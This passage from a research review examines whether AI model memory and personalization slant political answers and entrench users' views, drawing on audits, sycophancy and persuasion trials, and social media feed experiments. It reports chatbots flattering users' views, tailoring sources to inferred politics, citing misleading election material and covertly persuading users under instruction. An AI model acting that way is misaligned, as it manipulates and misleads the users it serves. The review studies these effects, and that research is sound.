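The balance score runs from −1, when all the sources lean left, to +1, when they all lean right. The Republican memory had the same effect on the score as swapping a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The Democratic memory could not shift the score as far, because the models' first three sources already leaned left without any memory.

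Remembering that a user was a professor or a real estate broker did not clearly change the sources, although in the United States professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups and brokers among the most Republican. The small change for brokers was away from their likely politics. An assistant may therefore need more than a job title to start catering to someone's politics. The experiment didn't test the fuller profile a real user might have, which could combine a job with a church, a home town and several years of questions.

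The increase in misinformation came from the Claude models. With the distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited it. Some of those citations may have been meant to rebut the article. But the memory also described a user working on a theory about the election, and even a critical citation could help such a user find more material.

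Hagar also included a placebo, a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, and found no detectable effect on the sources. Placebos are useful because extra text can change a model's behaviour even when it contains nothing about the user. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated, computer-generated conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15 percentage points more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more agreeable. An audit of a commercial product can't easily include a placebo, so it measures the effect of the whole memory feature, including any effect of having more text in the context.

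The models Hagar tested changed their sources, but the Princeton researchers found no substantial change in the sources ChatGPT used. This may be because the models in TRACE received an explicit memory every time, while ChatGPT seems to store few explicit political opinions and doesn't always use its memory.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover more models but usually with invented users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, counting agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, but a long, neutral text slightly lowered it. Personalization can affect a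 model's warmth and its judgment differently. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, evaluated nine models and found that the effect on independent judgment depended on the model's role. The system can also introduce errors when it writes a memory. If a user claims that an election was stolen and the assistant explains why it wasn't, the stored note may record only the user's claim, so the next conversation starts from that claim without the correction.

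### Adapting within a single conversation

An assistant can adapt to a user's politics without persistent memory. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with various political outlooks and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it from what they said. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

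The 60–90% range also needs a baseline, because a chatbot that was equally likely to drift towards the user or away would move towards the user in about half of all conversations by chance. Simulated users may also be more consistent than real people, who change the subject or concede a point. Still, other measures also provide evidence of adaptation.

This adaptation makes the effect of memory harder to predict. If a user reveals her politics in her first two messages, the assistant may adapt just as much without memory, and the memory-on and memory-off conversations will look alike. But memory could also let the assistant carry over the user's framing from the last conversation and use it in its first reply. An audit that asks one question per chat would measure only that first reply. Researchers could test both possibilities by sending the same scripted series of follow-up messages with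 memory on and off and scoring the slant of each reply separately.

### How far the results carry over

Using language models as judges makes audits practical, because scoring thousands of long answers by hand is slow. However, the models can make mistakes. If a judge places every answer half a point too far left, the difference between memory on and memory off doesn't change. But random errors spread the scores out, so a given shift looks smaller when measured in standard deviations (SD). For example, a shift of 0.08 points is 0.13 SD if the answers' true spread is 0.6 points, but only 0.10 SD if errors widen the spread to 0.8.

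The most serious scoring errors are those that depend on memory. An answer that begins "since you run a small business" may reveal that memory was on. A judge may also associate small businesses with Republicans and mark the answer as right-leaning even if its political content is balanced. Removing such phrases before scoring would help. Researchers can also run the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in a personal detail to see whether the detail affects the score.

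Human raters should also check a sample of the scores. In Jain and colleagues' study of personal advice, the AI judge matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report 92% agreement for their grader. But those graders scored whether a reply agreed with the user. Partisan slant may be harder to score because Democrats and Republicans can disagree about what a balanced answer looks like, so the human raters should include people from both parties.

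Set questions make answers comparable, but real users choose their own questions and often reveal their views in them. Someone who asks "Why are tariffs wrecking the economy?" has already told the assistant her opinion, so memory may add little. Neutral questions leave more for memory to supply and could overstate its effect in ordinary use. They could also understate it, if the questions are about Senate candidates and ChatGPT mostly remembers the user's views on schools. A better test would take political questions people had already asked and, with their permission, resend them with memory on and off. Researchers could then also see how often memory affects ordinary political conversations, which they can't learn from a set list.

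Many experiments use an API, a connection through which programs send text straight to a model, instead of the consumer product. This gives researchers control over the context, but the results may not transfer to the product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts within seconds of each other through the APIs and the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory switched off. Averaged over nine benchmarks, API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate and 2.1 points more consistent between runs. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts and adjusting the models' settings didn't reliably close the gap.

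Wang and colleagues studied mostly general abilities, not politics, and a gap between chat interfaces and APIs that is the same with and without memory would not affect a comparison of answers with memory on and off. But Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because the APIs don't expose the commercial ones, and Hagar wrote his memories by hand. These experiments show how models can respond to information about a user, but the Princeton audit is better evidence of how much ChatGPT's memory changed answers in practice, at least for questions about that election. Chat interfaces are also less consistent, so audits of real products may need more repetitions than API tests to detect the same shift.

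### Why slanted answers don't show changed beliefs

The Princeton researchers asked participants about their politics before sending the questions, and their results don't show whether ChatGPT's answers changed anyone's mind. A user may skim an answer, miss a change in emphasis that a judge can detect by comparing four versions side by side, or discount the assistant's agreement, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest people do.

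An answer's effect may also depend on how it compares with what the user already thinks. If the Ohio Republican's own position would score +2 on the judges' scale, the answers without memory (−1.5) and with memory (0) are both to the left of her. Both might then moderate her views, the one with memory less so. But the answer with memory, with the same slant score of 0, could instead harden her views if she had expected the assistant to disagree and took its neutrality as a sign that she was right.

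The size of the shift also doesn't settle whether it matters, because that depends on whether the effects of successive answers add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer one point further towards a user's side moves her belief by one point on a 100-point scale. Memory's average shift of 0.08 points would then move her by 0.08 points per answer, too little for any survey to detect. If the effects added up without fading, 50 political answers would move her by 4 points, which a large trial could detect. But she would never be more than 0.08 points from where she started if each effect faded before her next question.

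## What experiments show about chatbots and political attitudes

Chatbots can shift political attitudes within minutes when researchers instruct them to take a side. Researchers know much less about how assistants affect attitudes without such instructions, or what happens when people use them for weeks.

### When a chatbot agrees

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether an agreeable chatbot hardens political views. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, chatted briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them among four versions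 of the chatbot:

- The sycophantic version had instructions to validate and affirm the person's view.
- The disagreeable version had instructions to question that view and open the person up to others.
- The unprompted version discussed gun control with no special instructions.
- The control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control chat did. After a few minutes of chatting, the two groups therefore differed by about 5 points in how extreme their attitudes were.

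The unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Each group had only about 270 people, so the experiment may well have missed a rise of a point or so. The unprompted chatbot's result is the most relevant to a study of memory, because an ordinary assistant with a few notes about its user is closer to that chatbot than to one instructed to validate everything. The 2.68-point rise is better read as a measure of how much open, deliberate agreement can increase extremity in one session.

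Experiments have found different effects from chatbots given no special instructions. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, such a chatbot inflated people's confidence almost as much as one told to confirm their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. The task probably explains some of this difference. A chatbot giving examples of a number rule can easily give only those that fit the user's guess, whereas a question about gun control invites arguments from both sides. The moderating effect doesn't seem to disappear as people gain experience with chatbots. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who already used AI for personal advice, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by about 0.25 SD, compared with 0.18 SD among those who didn't.

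Rathje and colleagues' second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated the effect of praising the user's view from the effect of supplying facts that support it. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the user's view. Sycophantic chatbots that gave facts left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones that gave facts, but Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave none. Validation did make the conversations more enjoyable.

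That finding makes the small shifts in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT more worrying, because memory there seemed to change what the answers emphasized and not their tone. An assistant could harden users' views that way without flattering them. Users might not object, since Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and chose the sycophantic ones when given a choice.

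### When a chatbot argues for a side

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published large trials of chatbots that tried to persuade people. The *Nature* trials, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, were about elections. In the main one, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effects were larger among the roughly 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to *Scientific American*.

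Most of the change in attitudes came from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. People who already supported the candidate became only slightly more supportive, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the trials. Part of the reason may be that supporters had little room to move up the scale, and they had probably heard the arguments before. An assistant that repeats a user's own views may change her position less than one that argues with her, which is another reason to measure certainty separately from position.

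The *Science* trials were much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a position they had picked in advance. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. When the researchers contacted people again a month after an earlier GPT-4o trial, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

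Here too, models were more persuasive when they focused on facts. They shifted people's attitudes by 10.6 points when told to focus on information, compared with 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Their claims weren't always true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization. In one version, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, which is roughly what a very good political memory would contain. In others, they trained the model on personal data such as age, ideology and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic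 message.

These trials fixed in advance which side the chatbot argued for, so information about the user could only help the model choose better arguments for that side. The worry about memory is that this information will change which side the answer favours. A chatbot instructed to argue for a higher minimum wage will do so for everyone, but an ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it might stress low pay to a user recorded in its memory as a Democrat and job losses to one recorded as a Republican. The 0.43 points don't include any effect of that kind, so they don't show that memory hardly matters.

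### When a chatbot tries to reduce polarization

Chatbots can also pull people towards the middle. In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 811 Americans discussed US support for Ukraine with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter instructed the chatbot to move half of them to the middle of a seven-point scale and gave it fact-checked arguments to use. Polarization, meaning distance from that middle answer, was then about 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the control group. The difference was still statistically significant a month later, when 70% of participants completed a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

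The control group makes this result hard to interpret. Its chatbot was supposed to be neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel "validated in their opinions" and more confident in them, much like Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot. If the control chatbot hardened some views, the 20 points include that hardening as well as the moderation. The two can't be separated because there was no group that had no political conversation.

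Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, compared GPT-4o with paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments about immigration. Each reduced polarization by about 10 points, with no significant differences between them. Some of this reduction is probably regression to the mean, because Walter excluded everyone who started in the middle and measured change from people's own starting answers.

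Feelings about the parties can change separately from views on issues. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on an issue they cared about. Each then talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared the other groups with people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them, because most political conversations are like that.

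Affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, averaged 47.5 points at the start. It ended 5.3 points lower among people who had talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them, and 3.1 points lower among people who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them. The researchers found no effect on people's own positions. In a second survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of participants answered, the differences in affective polarization were no longer statistically significant.

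An assistant that remembers a user's party and adopts its outlook would resemble the chatbot in Kim and colleagues' trial that agreed with users and shared their party. That chatbot did not leave people with more extreme positions than the other chatbots did. But participants rated a summary of their own statement, so many probably started near the top of the scale, where further hardening would not show. The trial also had no group without a political chat, so we can't tell whether agreement raised affective polarization or the other conversations lowered it.

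Disagreement from a chatbot might occasionally backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views became more entrenched when a chatbot opposed them. This evidence came from an exploratory reading of what participants wrote, and the larger trials found the opposite on average. This possibility is still a reason to report results for strong partisans separately.

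### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the trial. The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or automation.

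A computer assigned people to three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of UBI when an opening arose | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | No persuasion instructions | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | No persuasion instructions | Openly argued against the person's view of UBI |

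The chatbot's covert instruction was to bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. People who started out neutral were randomly assigned a side. During the eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, so the result barely passed the researchers' one-sided test. One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, with an interval from 0.305 to 0.412. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion changed about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation changed 21 in 100.

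Dropouts are unlikely to explain the result. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and the people who answered were similar across groups. The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the states' voters, which limits how far the numbers generalize but doesn't bias the comparison between groups.

Timing exaggerates the contrast a little, because people answered the UBI questions immediately after the open conversation but possibly weeks after the last covert mention. If the open conversation's effect faded to between 36% and 42% of its original size, as GPT-4o's did over a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, still about four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure fading, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

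### How little persuasion people received

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users about UBI. After five weeks, only a third of its group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. But the chatbot had raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

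Low exposure explains at most part of the covert instruction's smaller effect. Being assigned to the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear at least one argument for the assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the open conversation's effect, on people who heard such an argument because of their assignment. This assumes that the covert instruction affected attitudes only through these arguments.

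Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the trial to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

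The effect may have faded between mentions. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimate was 0.099 SD. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.059 SD. These figures are only suggestive, because people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from everyone else. A separate test on the same service found a more lasting effect. Before the main trial, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and a difference of 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. A whole conversation about a subject may have a longer-lasting effect than a passing remark.

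### Why covert persuasion is only indirect evidence about entrenchment

The chatbot in this trial pushed against people's existing views, whereas entrenchment pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Researchers can't estimate the effect of agreement by reversing the sign of this result. People who already support a position have less room to move towards it than opponents do, which would make the effect of agreement smaller. But people may also be less guarded with a chatbot that agrees with them. Velez and colleagues' covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 SD, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw no such bias in chatbots that took their side. The risk of annoying users might discourage a company from covert persuasion, but it may not discourage the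 company from making chatbots that agree with users.

The trial also didn't vary memory. Many participants supplied a summary of their preferences written by their previous AI assistant, and the service could use it in every group, so comparing the groups doesn't show what effect the summary had. The trial can't show whether ordinary use made people more or less extreme either, because all three groups used a chatbot for eight weeks.

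Memory could affect the answer to any political question the user asks, if the assistant knows her views on the issue, whereas an instruction about UBI needs a conversation that gives the assistant a chance to bring it up. These answers are also likely to be longer and more relevant to her than a remark about UBI in a conversation about rent.

The trial's most useful evidence may be how rarely political subjects came up. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Only 0.74% of the 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms, even though the election was approaching and most participants were regular voters. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis in which 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

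At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about five on these subjects in eight weeks, or one every 12 days. Memory would have few chances to entrench the average user's beliefs. However, averages can hide a small group who discuss politics with an assistant every day. They would have by far the most exposure, although Velez and colleagues point out that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

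### Trials that did vary memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied a chatbot's memory directly, but in conversations about relationships. Participants discussed a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship with the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, updated every night. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand. In the control group, it kept nothing. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. About 10% of participants dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

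People in the memory and survey groups rated their chatbots as much more personalized (by 0.67 and 0.79 SD). But on most outcomes, repeated use mattered more than personalization. Closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group, and averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over the days, whether or not it remembered them. Researchers who followed only users with memory would have wrongly attributed these increases to memory.

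Two exploratory findings suggest how memory could affect political views. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the memory group, so memory may lead users to supply more of the information it relies on. After the last session, people in that group also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones, in a separate task about new uses for a household object. The researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few would probably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

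After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, by 0.35 SD. The chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember, so memory could not have caused this difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause was the instructions on how to personalize, which they had given to the memory and survey chatbots but not to the control one. Differences later in the week could also come partly from those instructions and be mistaken for effects of memory.

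The null results on closeness and reliance are weak evidence about political attitudes. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.30 SD, almost nine times the covert effect in Velez and colleagues' trial. Advice about a friendship also differs from a discussion of tariffs, because the chatbot has only one person's account of the friendship and no independent evidence to select from.

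An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) mainly tested what happens when a chatbot tries, more or less strongly, to form a relationship with its user. It also gave some people a chatbot with access to their previous chats. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the results, this access had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, and to think that AI in general is conscious. It is an open question whether people give more weight to political answers from an AI they see as a friend.

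Researchers have tested the effects of sycophancy over a longer period than those of memory. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies, including a three-week experiment with a representative US sample. It found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Repeated agreement from a chatbot can therefore affect people outside the chat, but these studies were about personal life.

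### The combination nobody has tested

The trials that come closest to the question each lack something it needs:

| Trial | Time using the chatbot | What differed between groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | One short chat | Agreement or disagreement | Political extremity and certainty |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One chat | Persuasion methods, including personalization | Political opinions |
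| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks | Covert arguments against the user's view | Opinions on UBI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Memory, a survey profile or neither | Closeness, reliance and disclosure |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Up to three weeks | Sycophancy | Close relationships |

None of these experiments compared the same assistant with and without memory over weeks of ordinary use and then measured political beliefs. Combining their results can't fill that gap. The 2.68-point rise in extremity came from a chatbot instructed to agree, and nobody knows whether the much weaker slant that memory adds would have a proportionally smaller effect or none. The rise was also measured right after the chat. If the typical user has 12 days between political conversations, the effect of one agreeable answer would have to last that long for the next to add to it. The evidence that effects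 persist comes from chatbots set up to change people's minds. The effect of confirming a view the user already holds might fade sooner, or it might last longer because friends and news sources keep confirming that view too.

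## What the large experiments on social media feeds did and found

Social media feeds also adapt to their users, and researchers have studied them in trials lasting weeks or months. Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) use algorithms to choose and order the posts each person sees, partly based on what that person has clicked on before. As with memory, the worry is that opinions will harden, in this case because people click on posts they agree with and the algorithm shows them more of the same. Feed experiments test this by randomly assigning users to different versions of the feed. Most have changed what people saw far more than they changed anyone's politics, but the results depended on which outcomes the researchers measured and whether they switched a feature of the feed on or off.

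### How the US 2020 study worked

Outside academics ran the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study jointly with Meta, which owns both platforms. Researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Fifteen more academics joined them. By May 2025 the project had produced six papers, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023, since updated). Four of them report experiments, and the other two describe how political news and misinformation spread on Facebook.

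*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the procedure. In August and September 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of people's Facebook feeds. Those who consented answered two surveys about their politics. Half of them, chosen at random, then had an altered feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the other half kept their usual one. Participants were not told which feed they had. They answered three more surveys during that time, two of them after the election, while Meta's systems logged what they saw and clicked on. The researchers could therefore check whether the treatment had changed people's feeds and whether it had changed their attitudes.

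They also preregistered the trial, publishing their outcomes and planned analyses before they had the data, so they couldn't later pick the outcomes that looked most interesting. They committed to ending the treatment before the election if it changed certain measures of participants' welfare much more than expected. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication, but critics dispute how independent this made the research.

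Few people accepted the invitations. Iyer reports that 14.6 million users saw an invitation to the trial that removed reshared posts, and 1.3% consented. Participants were unusually heavy Facebook users. Even those with an unaltered feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average monthly user, so the results may not hold for people who use Facebook less. The researchers weighted the answers to make the sample more like Facebook users in general.

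### Three altered feeds

Three of the experiments changed the feed itself. One replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts, meaning those that a friend, group or page had passed on from someone else. The third lowered the ranking of all content from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. The table shows how each altered feed changed what participants saw on Facebook. The time differences are calculated from comparisons with the average monthly user.

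| Feed | Posts from sources on the user's side | Posts from sources on the other side | Time on Facebook, compared with the usual feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 21% less |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 5% less |
| Fewer posts from the user's side | 36.2% | 27.9% | No significant change |

None of the three feeds significantly changed affective polarization or people's positions on issues. These null results may have different causes, because the treatments were quite different.

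Showing the newest posts first barely changed the political balance of people's feeds. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, it increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% and political content by 15.2%, and cut uncivil posts by 43%. More misinformation might push people apart and less incivility might bring them together, so the null result could be due to effects that cancelled out. The result is weak evidence about what happens when a feed shows people more of what they already believe.

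Removing reshares from participants' Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, although it is less certain that this would hold for all Facebook users. Because the treatment affected what people learned, inattention is a less plausible explanation for its lack of effect on their attitudes.

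The trial that reduced like-minded content is the closest parallel to an assistant's memory, because it varied how much people heard from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each of the 23,377 participants and classified pages and groups by the leanings of their audiences. On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 143 posts from their own side out of 267, and people with the altered feed saw 92 out of 255. Less than half of the lost share went to the other side's sources, and the rest went to sources with no clear leaning.

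Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes. For seven of them, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 SD in either direction. The eighth was how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The estimated effect was a 0.056 SD closer match, which wasn't statistically significant and was the opposite of what one would expect from showing people less of their own side. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight attitudes. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

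Participants saw a third less like-minded content, but most of the posts they lost had nothing to do with politics. If 13.5% of them were political, the average for Facebook feeds in the chronological trial, participants lost about seven political posts a day from their own side. They could still hear from that side on television, on other websites and from friends.

The researchers also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. They warn that adding such content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. The worry about an assistant's memory is that it adds agreement, and this trial didn't test the effect of adding agreement.

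### Leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested a much stronger treatment. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for the first of those weeks, so that both groups left the platform and differed mainly in how long they stayed away. Over the remaining five weeks, the treatment cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83%.

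Even this had little effect on polarization. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD on issue positions. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among Facebook users and 0.030 SD among Instagram users, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

Leaving Facebook did change other outcomes. It reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It also reduced knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 SD. Support for Trump may have fallen by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

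In an earlier trial, before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the 2020 result may differ because people get a lot of political information from other sources during a presidential campaign, or because the two trials asked about different issues. If either explanation is right, a null result from one election may not hold at another time or for other questions.

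### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the participants in the Meta trials had already been using Facebook or Instagram, many of them for years. If a feed had shaped their views long ago, changing it for three months might not undo the effect. A study of X offers the best evidence on this, because some of its participants had been avoiding X's algorithmic feed.

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts only from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study,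 about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. Random assignment switched the algorithm off for about half of them, and on for about half of those who had started on the chronological feed.

The results below are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it. About 85% said they stuck to it always or most of the time. Positive numbers for the first four outcomes mean more conservative answers (or, for Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin ones).

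| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (SD) | Effect of switching it off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Use of X | +0.140 | −0.055 |

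Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

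If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. The p-value for the estimate implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, so the researchers would very probably have detected a fall that large. The group that could switch off was also about three times the size of the group that could switch on. A small sample therefore doesn't explain why switching off and switching on had different effects.

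Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain this. The algorithm promoted posts from conservatives and political activists and demoted posts from news organizations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so still sees posts from many of them.

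The asymmetry might also arise because people who seek out a chronological feed react more strongly to an algorithm than other people would. Randomization made the people who switched comparable only with those who stayed on the same starting feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, whiter and more educated than those who had kept the default, and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

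It is also unclear how much of this was entrenchment. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, Republicans would have a positive reinforcement score, because they moved further towards their own side, and Democrats would score near zero. But the sample was too small for a reliable comparison between parties. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they can't tell where each person started on those subjects.

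### Moving hostile posts up or down

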